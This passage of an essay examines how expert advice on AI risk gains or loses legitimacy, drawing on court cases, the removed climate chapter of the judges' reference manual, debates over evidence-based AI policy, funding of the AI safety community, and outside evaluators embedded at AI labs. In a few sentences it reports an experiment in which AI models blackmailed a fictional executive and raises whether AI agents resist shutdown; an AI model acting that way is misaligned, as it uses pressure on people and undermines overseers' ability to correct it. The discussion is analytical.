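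The record is better for Hawley and Blumenthal. They led the 2023 hearings, published their licensing plan four months after the first one, and later sponsored a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, which Blumenthal promoted at the "Rogue AI" hearing. The witnesses had less influence on Hawley's plan for a liability bill, which he announced the day before they spoke. Roll Call describes the bill as making companies liable for "reckless" design, so a victim would have to prove much more than under the strict liability that Ohm recommended. New York's council also wrote its bills before its hearing, and Menin was already defending them in late September, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026).

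Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that companies will have automated AI research by a few months after that.

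## How a contested science of risk gains or loses legitimacy

Lawmakers who listen to Hinton, Bengio or Kokotajlo cannot check for themselves whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, so they have to decide whether these are the right people to rely on. A body of experts has legitimacy if courts, lawmakers and the public accept that it is entitled to be relied on. Legitimate experts can still be wrong. American courts accepted bite-mark comparison for decades before a presidential council reported in 2016 that nobody had shown the method to be valid.

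Legitimacy also differs from admission in court, which concerns one witness in one case. In *Held v. Montana*, the judge let the state's economist testify but gave his testimony no weight. Legitimacy is different from popularity too. Chevron is unlikely to have welcomed the IPCC's finding that people are warming the planet, but its lawyer quoted that finding to Judge Alsup, presumably because he knew the judge would accept the source.

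### Drawing the line around science

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary work" to the arguments people use to separate science from everything else. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observation when he was competing with clergymen for authority, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions were fair. Gieryn found that scientists do boundary work when they want to gain authority over a new subject, exclude a rival, or keep politicians from interfering.

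In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four replied that the letter's hypothetical risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They wanted attention on the harm AI was already doing. Two months later, Sam Altman and Stuart Russell signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two subjects on which governments already consult scientists.

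Bender's group was excluding a rival, while the organisers of the statement were claiming authority over a new subject. OpenAI's lawyers were also excluding someone when they called Russell a "doomer". Boundary work is sometimes fair, and the anatomists who drove phrenology out of Victorian science were right to reject it. A judge can test such an argument by ignoring the label and checking whether an objection remains. Whether an AI agent will resist being switched off doesn't depend on the researcher's moral philosophy, so "longtermism" is a poor objection to research on that question. The complaint about neglected present harms passes the test because it is about priorities.

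### How law changes the science it uses

In *Science at the Bar* (1995), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, argued that law and science shape each other, rather than scientists finishing their work and judges then applying it. The early history of DNA evidence fits her account well. In *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York murder case, prosecutors said that blood on the defendant's watch matched a victim's. Experts from both sides met without the lawyers and agreed that the laboratory's data were too poor to support the match, and the judge excluded it. Over the next few years, laboratories and the National Academies worked out better standards, partly so that DNA evidence would survive the next challenge. Earlier judges had thus helped to bring about the written procedures that later judges praised in programs like STRmix.

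California may now be shaping the science of "loss of control" in the same way. Under SB 53, developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A researcher who counts official reports in 2030 might find almost none and conclude that AI systems rarely escape control, even though the count would be low largely because of the legislature's definition. Courts could be more useful by demanding error rates for capability evaluations, which would give companies and plaintiffs a reason to pay someone to measure them.

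### Who should count as an expert

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who with Caudill want judges to tell jurors what the scientific consensus is, published an influential account of expertise in 2002. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Formal qualifications don't reliably indicate either kind. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British government scientists badly misjudged how long radioactive caesium would contaminate sheep in the Cumbrian hills. They ignored local farmers, who had no certificates but had contributory expertise because they knew how the sheep grazed.

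Collins tested the second kind on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and he and one of them answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine physicists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which of the two was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins.

This distinction helps with the dispute over the experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Anthropic's researchers know best how they built the scenario and what the models did. But inferring an intention from behaviour is an old problem in the study of animals and people, and a prize for inventing neural networks is not much of a qualification for it. Christopher Summerfield, who compared such experiments to the ape-language research of the 1970s, is a cognitive neuroscientist. A court could sensibly hear an engineer on what the models did and someone with Summerfield's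 training on what that behaviour means.

Collins and Evans's account of expertise is less helpful to a judge who suspects a witness is bluffing. If an interactional expert is someone who can pass for a specialist, only a specialist can catch an impostor, and the judge must again rely on other experts.

### The missing chapter in the judges' manual

Few expert bodies have had more legitimacy with American judges than the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts. It first published the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies. The fourth edition, the first new one in almost 15 years, appeared on December 31, 2025, with new chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science. Jessica Wentz, a lawyer at Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and Radley Horton, a Columbia climate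 scientist, wrote the roughly 90-page climate chapter.

On January 29, 2026, 27 Republican attorneys general (Schachtman counted 24) asked the center to withdraw the climate science chapter. Four days later, 22 attorneys general urged Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut off its funding. On February 6, the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, wrote back that the center had "omitted" the chapter, without giving a reason. The chapter had been in the manual for 37 days. *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints* (Clark, 2026) reported that the Republican Attorneys General Association celebrated the end of "ridiculous WOKE climate science".

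The National Academy of Sciences left the chapter on its own website for another six months while the pressure grew. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) describes what happened. In March, a group of Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke federal grants to both institutions. In May, House Republicans asked the administration to consider barring the academies from all federal funding. In July, President Trump said he was ordering officials to look at the academies' contracts and grants. The Academy took the chapter down on August 7.

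### The case against the chapter

The attorneys general had two complaints, and the weaker one was about the chapter's content. They told the center that the chapter gave "conclusive opinions on matters of serious dispute", and cited as one example the finding that people have warmed the planet.

The critics' objections to who had written the chapter were stronger. Montana Department of Justice's *Letter to National Academy of Sciences re Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026), which 21 attorneys general signed, pointed out that Wentz had written teaching material for the Climate Judiciary Project, a programme that trains judges, and had argued in a court brief for phasing out fossil fuels as quickly as possible. The chapter's acknowledgements thanked Michael Burger, who runs the Sabin Center, for his feedback. Burger also represents Honolulu in its suit against oil companies and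 works with the law firm behind most of the American climate cases. At least three of the researchers cited in the chapter gave expert evidence in 2025 for parties bringing climate suits or defending climate laws.

Emails that the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff released in September made Burger's part look worse. Pielke (2026) quotes them at length in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*. He has long criticized this kind of litigation, so his account is partisan as well as second-hand, but the quotations are specific. In December 2022, an adviser to the academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on his 2020 article. Burger disclosed his work for the cities and states suing oil companies. In March 2023, the Judicial Center told him that the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable" for him to be an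 author. He agreed, but kept helping with the drafts "behind the scenes", as he put it.

Pielke also found that more than 40 percent of the text on extreme weather came word for word, or nearly so, from the 2020 article, which he calls ghost authorship. That label goes too far, because Wentz and Horton co-authored the article and a footnote in the chapter acknowledged it. Burger's continued involvement is a more serious problem, because the overseeing committee had acted on the conflict of interest and readers of the finished chapter would have assumed that he had only commented on it.

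Schachtman, who admits that he has not read the chapter, points out that judges are not supposed to educate themselves about the disputed facts of a pending case outside the courtroom, where neither side can answer. In 1992, an appeals court removed a judge from asbestos litigation because he had attended a conference that featured the plaintiffs' experts and was partly funded with the plaintiffs' money. A manual can avoid this danger only if both sides trust it. In *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (National Law Review, 2026), a forensic accountant makes the related argument that the chapter would not meet the standards the manual teaches judges to apply to witnesses.

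### The case for it

Wentz and Horton (2026) replied in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"* that the only finding they had presented as settled was that people are causing climate change. They took it from the IPCC, which American judges had cited in at least 48 opinions without doubting its credibility on the subject. They knew of no active American case in which the parties seriously disputed that finding. They had taken no position on whether climate change had caused any particular injury, and they had told judges that the IPCC might be wrong where newer research contradicted it.

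The attorneys general also complained that the chapter ignored a 2025 Department of Energy report that played down the danger of climate change. Leaving it out was reasonable. The administration had picked the report's five authors, all known for contrarian views, and they met in secret and published without peer review. More than 85 scientists and other experts wrote a detailed rebuttal. On January 30, 2026, the day after the attorneys general sent their letter, a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the law in how it set up the group.

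Others defended how the manual is made. Marcia McNutt, the Academy's president, said that one committee of judges and scientists had overseen the draft and a separate group had reviewed it anonymously (Eos, 2026). David Faigman, a law school dean, said that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not have to include people who oppose vaccines. Hank Greely, who co-wrote the manual's neuroscience chapter, called the removal "absurd" (Inside Climate News, *Scientists, Engineers and Legal Experts Condemn Partisan Attack on Scientific Reference Manual*).

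These defences are convincing on the science of warming, but they do not answer the complaint about Burger. Most of the defenders made their case before they could have known the full complaint. The comparison with vaccines does not answer it either, because the worry was about a lawyer with clients in pending cases, not about a missing dissenter. The chapter may well have been accurate even though the process of writing it was flawed.

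### Where the review stands, and why consensus did not help

The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announces an independent review of how the chapter came about and says it is not about "the validity of climate science". The Academy did not name the reviewer. A spokesperson expected the work to finish by the fall, according to Clark, but by early December the Academy had announced no result. Congress went ahead with a hearing on November 19 without waiting for the result. House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Climate of Bias* (2026) listed two witnesses for it: the West Virginia attorney general, who had led the original complaint, and a researcher at a Texas think tank. Neither represented the Academy or the chapter's authors.

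The center's failure to defend the chapter is weak evidence that the charge of bias was true, because an institution that has just learned that 22 attorneys general want Congress to defund it might drop a sound chapter almost as readily as a biased one. The National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group with no connection to the Academy, argues in *The Climate Science Controversy* that the failure is strong, though not conclusive, evidence of bias.

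The chapter had nearly everything that is supposed to protect expert advice: peer review, judges on the overseeing committee, the backing of the country's leading scientific academy, and a central finding that even an oil company had accepted in court. Two scientific societies publicly asked for its return. None of this helped much, because scientists agree that people are warming the planet, while the lawsuits are about which companies should pay for which damage. Critics could attack the people who had written about that second question, and threaten the publishers' budgets, without disputing that people are warming the planet. Shortly after the academies published a separate review of the science of attributing disasters to climate change, a House committee threatened them with a subpoena, according to an article posted by the Sustainable Energy and Environment Coalition.

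More agreement among AI researchers probably won't protect their advice from the same treatment. They agree much less to begin with, and judges will usually ask questions about AI that are as specific as how much one company contributed to a flood.

### How much evidence should AI policy wait for?

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that lawmakers should base AI policy on scientific evidence and write policies that produce more of it. The group included Arvind Narayanan, as well as Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had just finished advising California. They noted that fields differ in what they accept as evidence, with health officials preferring randomised trials and economic officials acting on forecasts from models. They wanted companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices,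 and legal protection for outsiders who probe AI systems in good faith.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already attacked the slogan, though not most of these proposals, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that a high standard of proof favours acting on harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and that companies control much of the evidence. Cigarette makers had used the same demand for proof to delay regulation. They also reported undisclosed company ties among people who had signed an earlier essay by Bommasani and many of the same colleagues. They listed 15 things a government could do to learn more about AI risk, including registering powerful models, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. One, written with courts in mind, would let a judge compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

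The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want laws that require disclosure. Such laws are fairly cheap and would be worth having even if AI turned out to be safe. It is harder to decide on expensive or irreversible measures, such as a long halt to training. Casper and his co-authors are right that nobody should have to wait for a catastrophe to prove that one was possible. But people can use the argument that "the evidence will come too late" to support any precaution against any danger, so it doesn't help a legislature choose among them. Lawmakers still need somebody to give them some estimate of the risk.

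### A small community with shared funders

Many of the people who offer such estimates belong to one community. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that this community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might first read about AI catastrophe on a forum, get career advice there on preventing it, win a prize for an essay on it, and later appear in a survey as one of the experts worried about it.

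Funding is also concentrated. The largest philanthropic funder has been Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping fund fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. A member of Congress could therefore hear the same view from a witness, a think tank and her own staff without knowing that one donor had supported all three.

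Defenders of the field have good replies. Hinton and Bengio were famous before they took up the subject and did not need anyone's grant. The British government's AI Security Institute, which does not need Moskovitz's money, has also reported weaknesses in AI safeguards. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers and found that much safety research deals with ordinary engineering problems, such as systems that fail when conditions change. And pointing to researchers' shared funding or calling them "doomers" does not show whether a particular experiment is sound.

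The criticism applies most strongly to personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Anyone with access to the model can rerun an experiment, whoever paid for it, but these estimates rest on judgment, and people who have read the same forums for ten years don't judge independently. By Goldman's reasoning, the fiftieth such estimate should change a lawmaker's view very little. She would learn more from one economist or security engineer who started out sceptical and changed his mind.

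### Who checks the companies?

Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from the developers' own employees. This evidence has some value. Anthropic's report that its own model had resorted to blackmail, for example, was more believable because it was embarrassing. But a company chooses which results to publish, and outsiders can't see the ones it left out.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, would have access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations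 publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But the law gives bank examiners their powers and makes corruptly obstructing them a federal crime, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Even legal power may not be enough. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding against the bank. The Reserve Bank denied that this was why it fired her, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

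OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers is similar. On October 9, 2026, it announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

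Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect some secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each account is true, because OpenAI has the records. California's new protection for AI whistleblowers may not help much, because it covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, and a conversation with an outside evaluator might not qualify.

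Whoever is right, the dismissals make OpenAI's safety research harder to rely on. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking too freely to an evaluator, they will tell the evaluator less, and a clean report will be weaker evidence. OpenAI could repair some of the damage by letting someone both sides accept read the file and publish a conclusion.

The outside evaluators are fairly independent of the companies but not of one another. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and most of these groups come from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Someone who distrusts that community would find a government evaluator, or a team of engineers from aviation or nuclear power, more convincing.

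### What adds legitimacy and what drains it

An expert body can gain legitimacy from a mistake if it handles it well. In 2007, the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. After critics exposed the error, the IPCC admitted it in January 2010 and asked an outside council of science academies to examine its procedures. It then adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy. In 2018, Chevron's lawyer quoted the IPCC to a federal judge. The Academy's review of the climate chapter could do similar good if the reviewer is plainly independent and the Academy publishes the whole report, including anything that embarrasses it.

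Agreement between opponents is also persuasive. The experts in *Castro* worked for different sides, so their joint statement carried more weight than either side's testimony. AI companies and their critics could issue a joint statement after the next serious incident. OpenAI and METR came close in August 2026, when they published separate reports on the Hugging Face breach on the same day so readers could compare them. Forecasters can earn trust by making predictions that others can soon check, as Kokotajlo did when he gave senators a forecast for the end of 2028.

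Undisclosed interests reduce legitimacy even when the work is good. If the manual had stated that a lawyer for the cities suing oil companies had helped with the drafts, judges could have allowed for it, and critics would have had much less to expose. Carelessness also does damage, as when a judge excluded Jeff Hancock's declaration because it contained invented citations. The Judicial Center damaged its own credibility by removing a chapter without saying what was wrong with it, and judges still don't know whether they should distrust the science, the authors or only the politics.

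Threats to an expert body's funding may do the most lasting harm. The attorneys general noted that the federal government gives the academies more than $200 million, their largest source of money. If the academies now publish a cautious report on climate change or AI, readers will have to wonder whether the caution reflects weak evidence or fear of losing funding.
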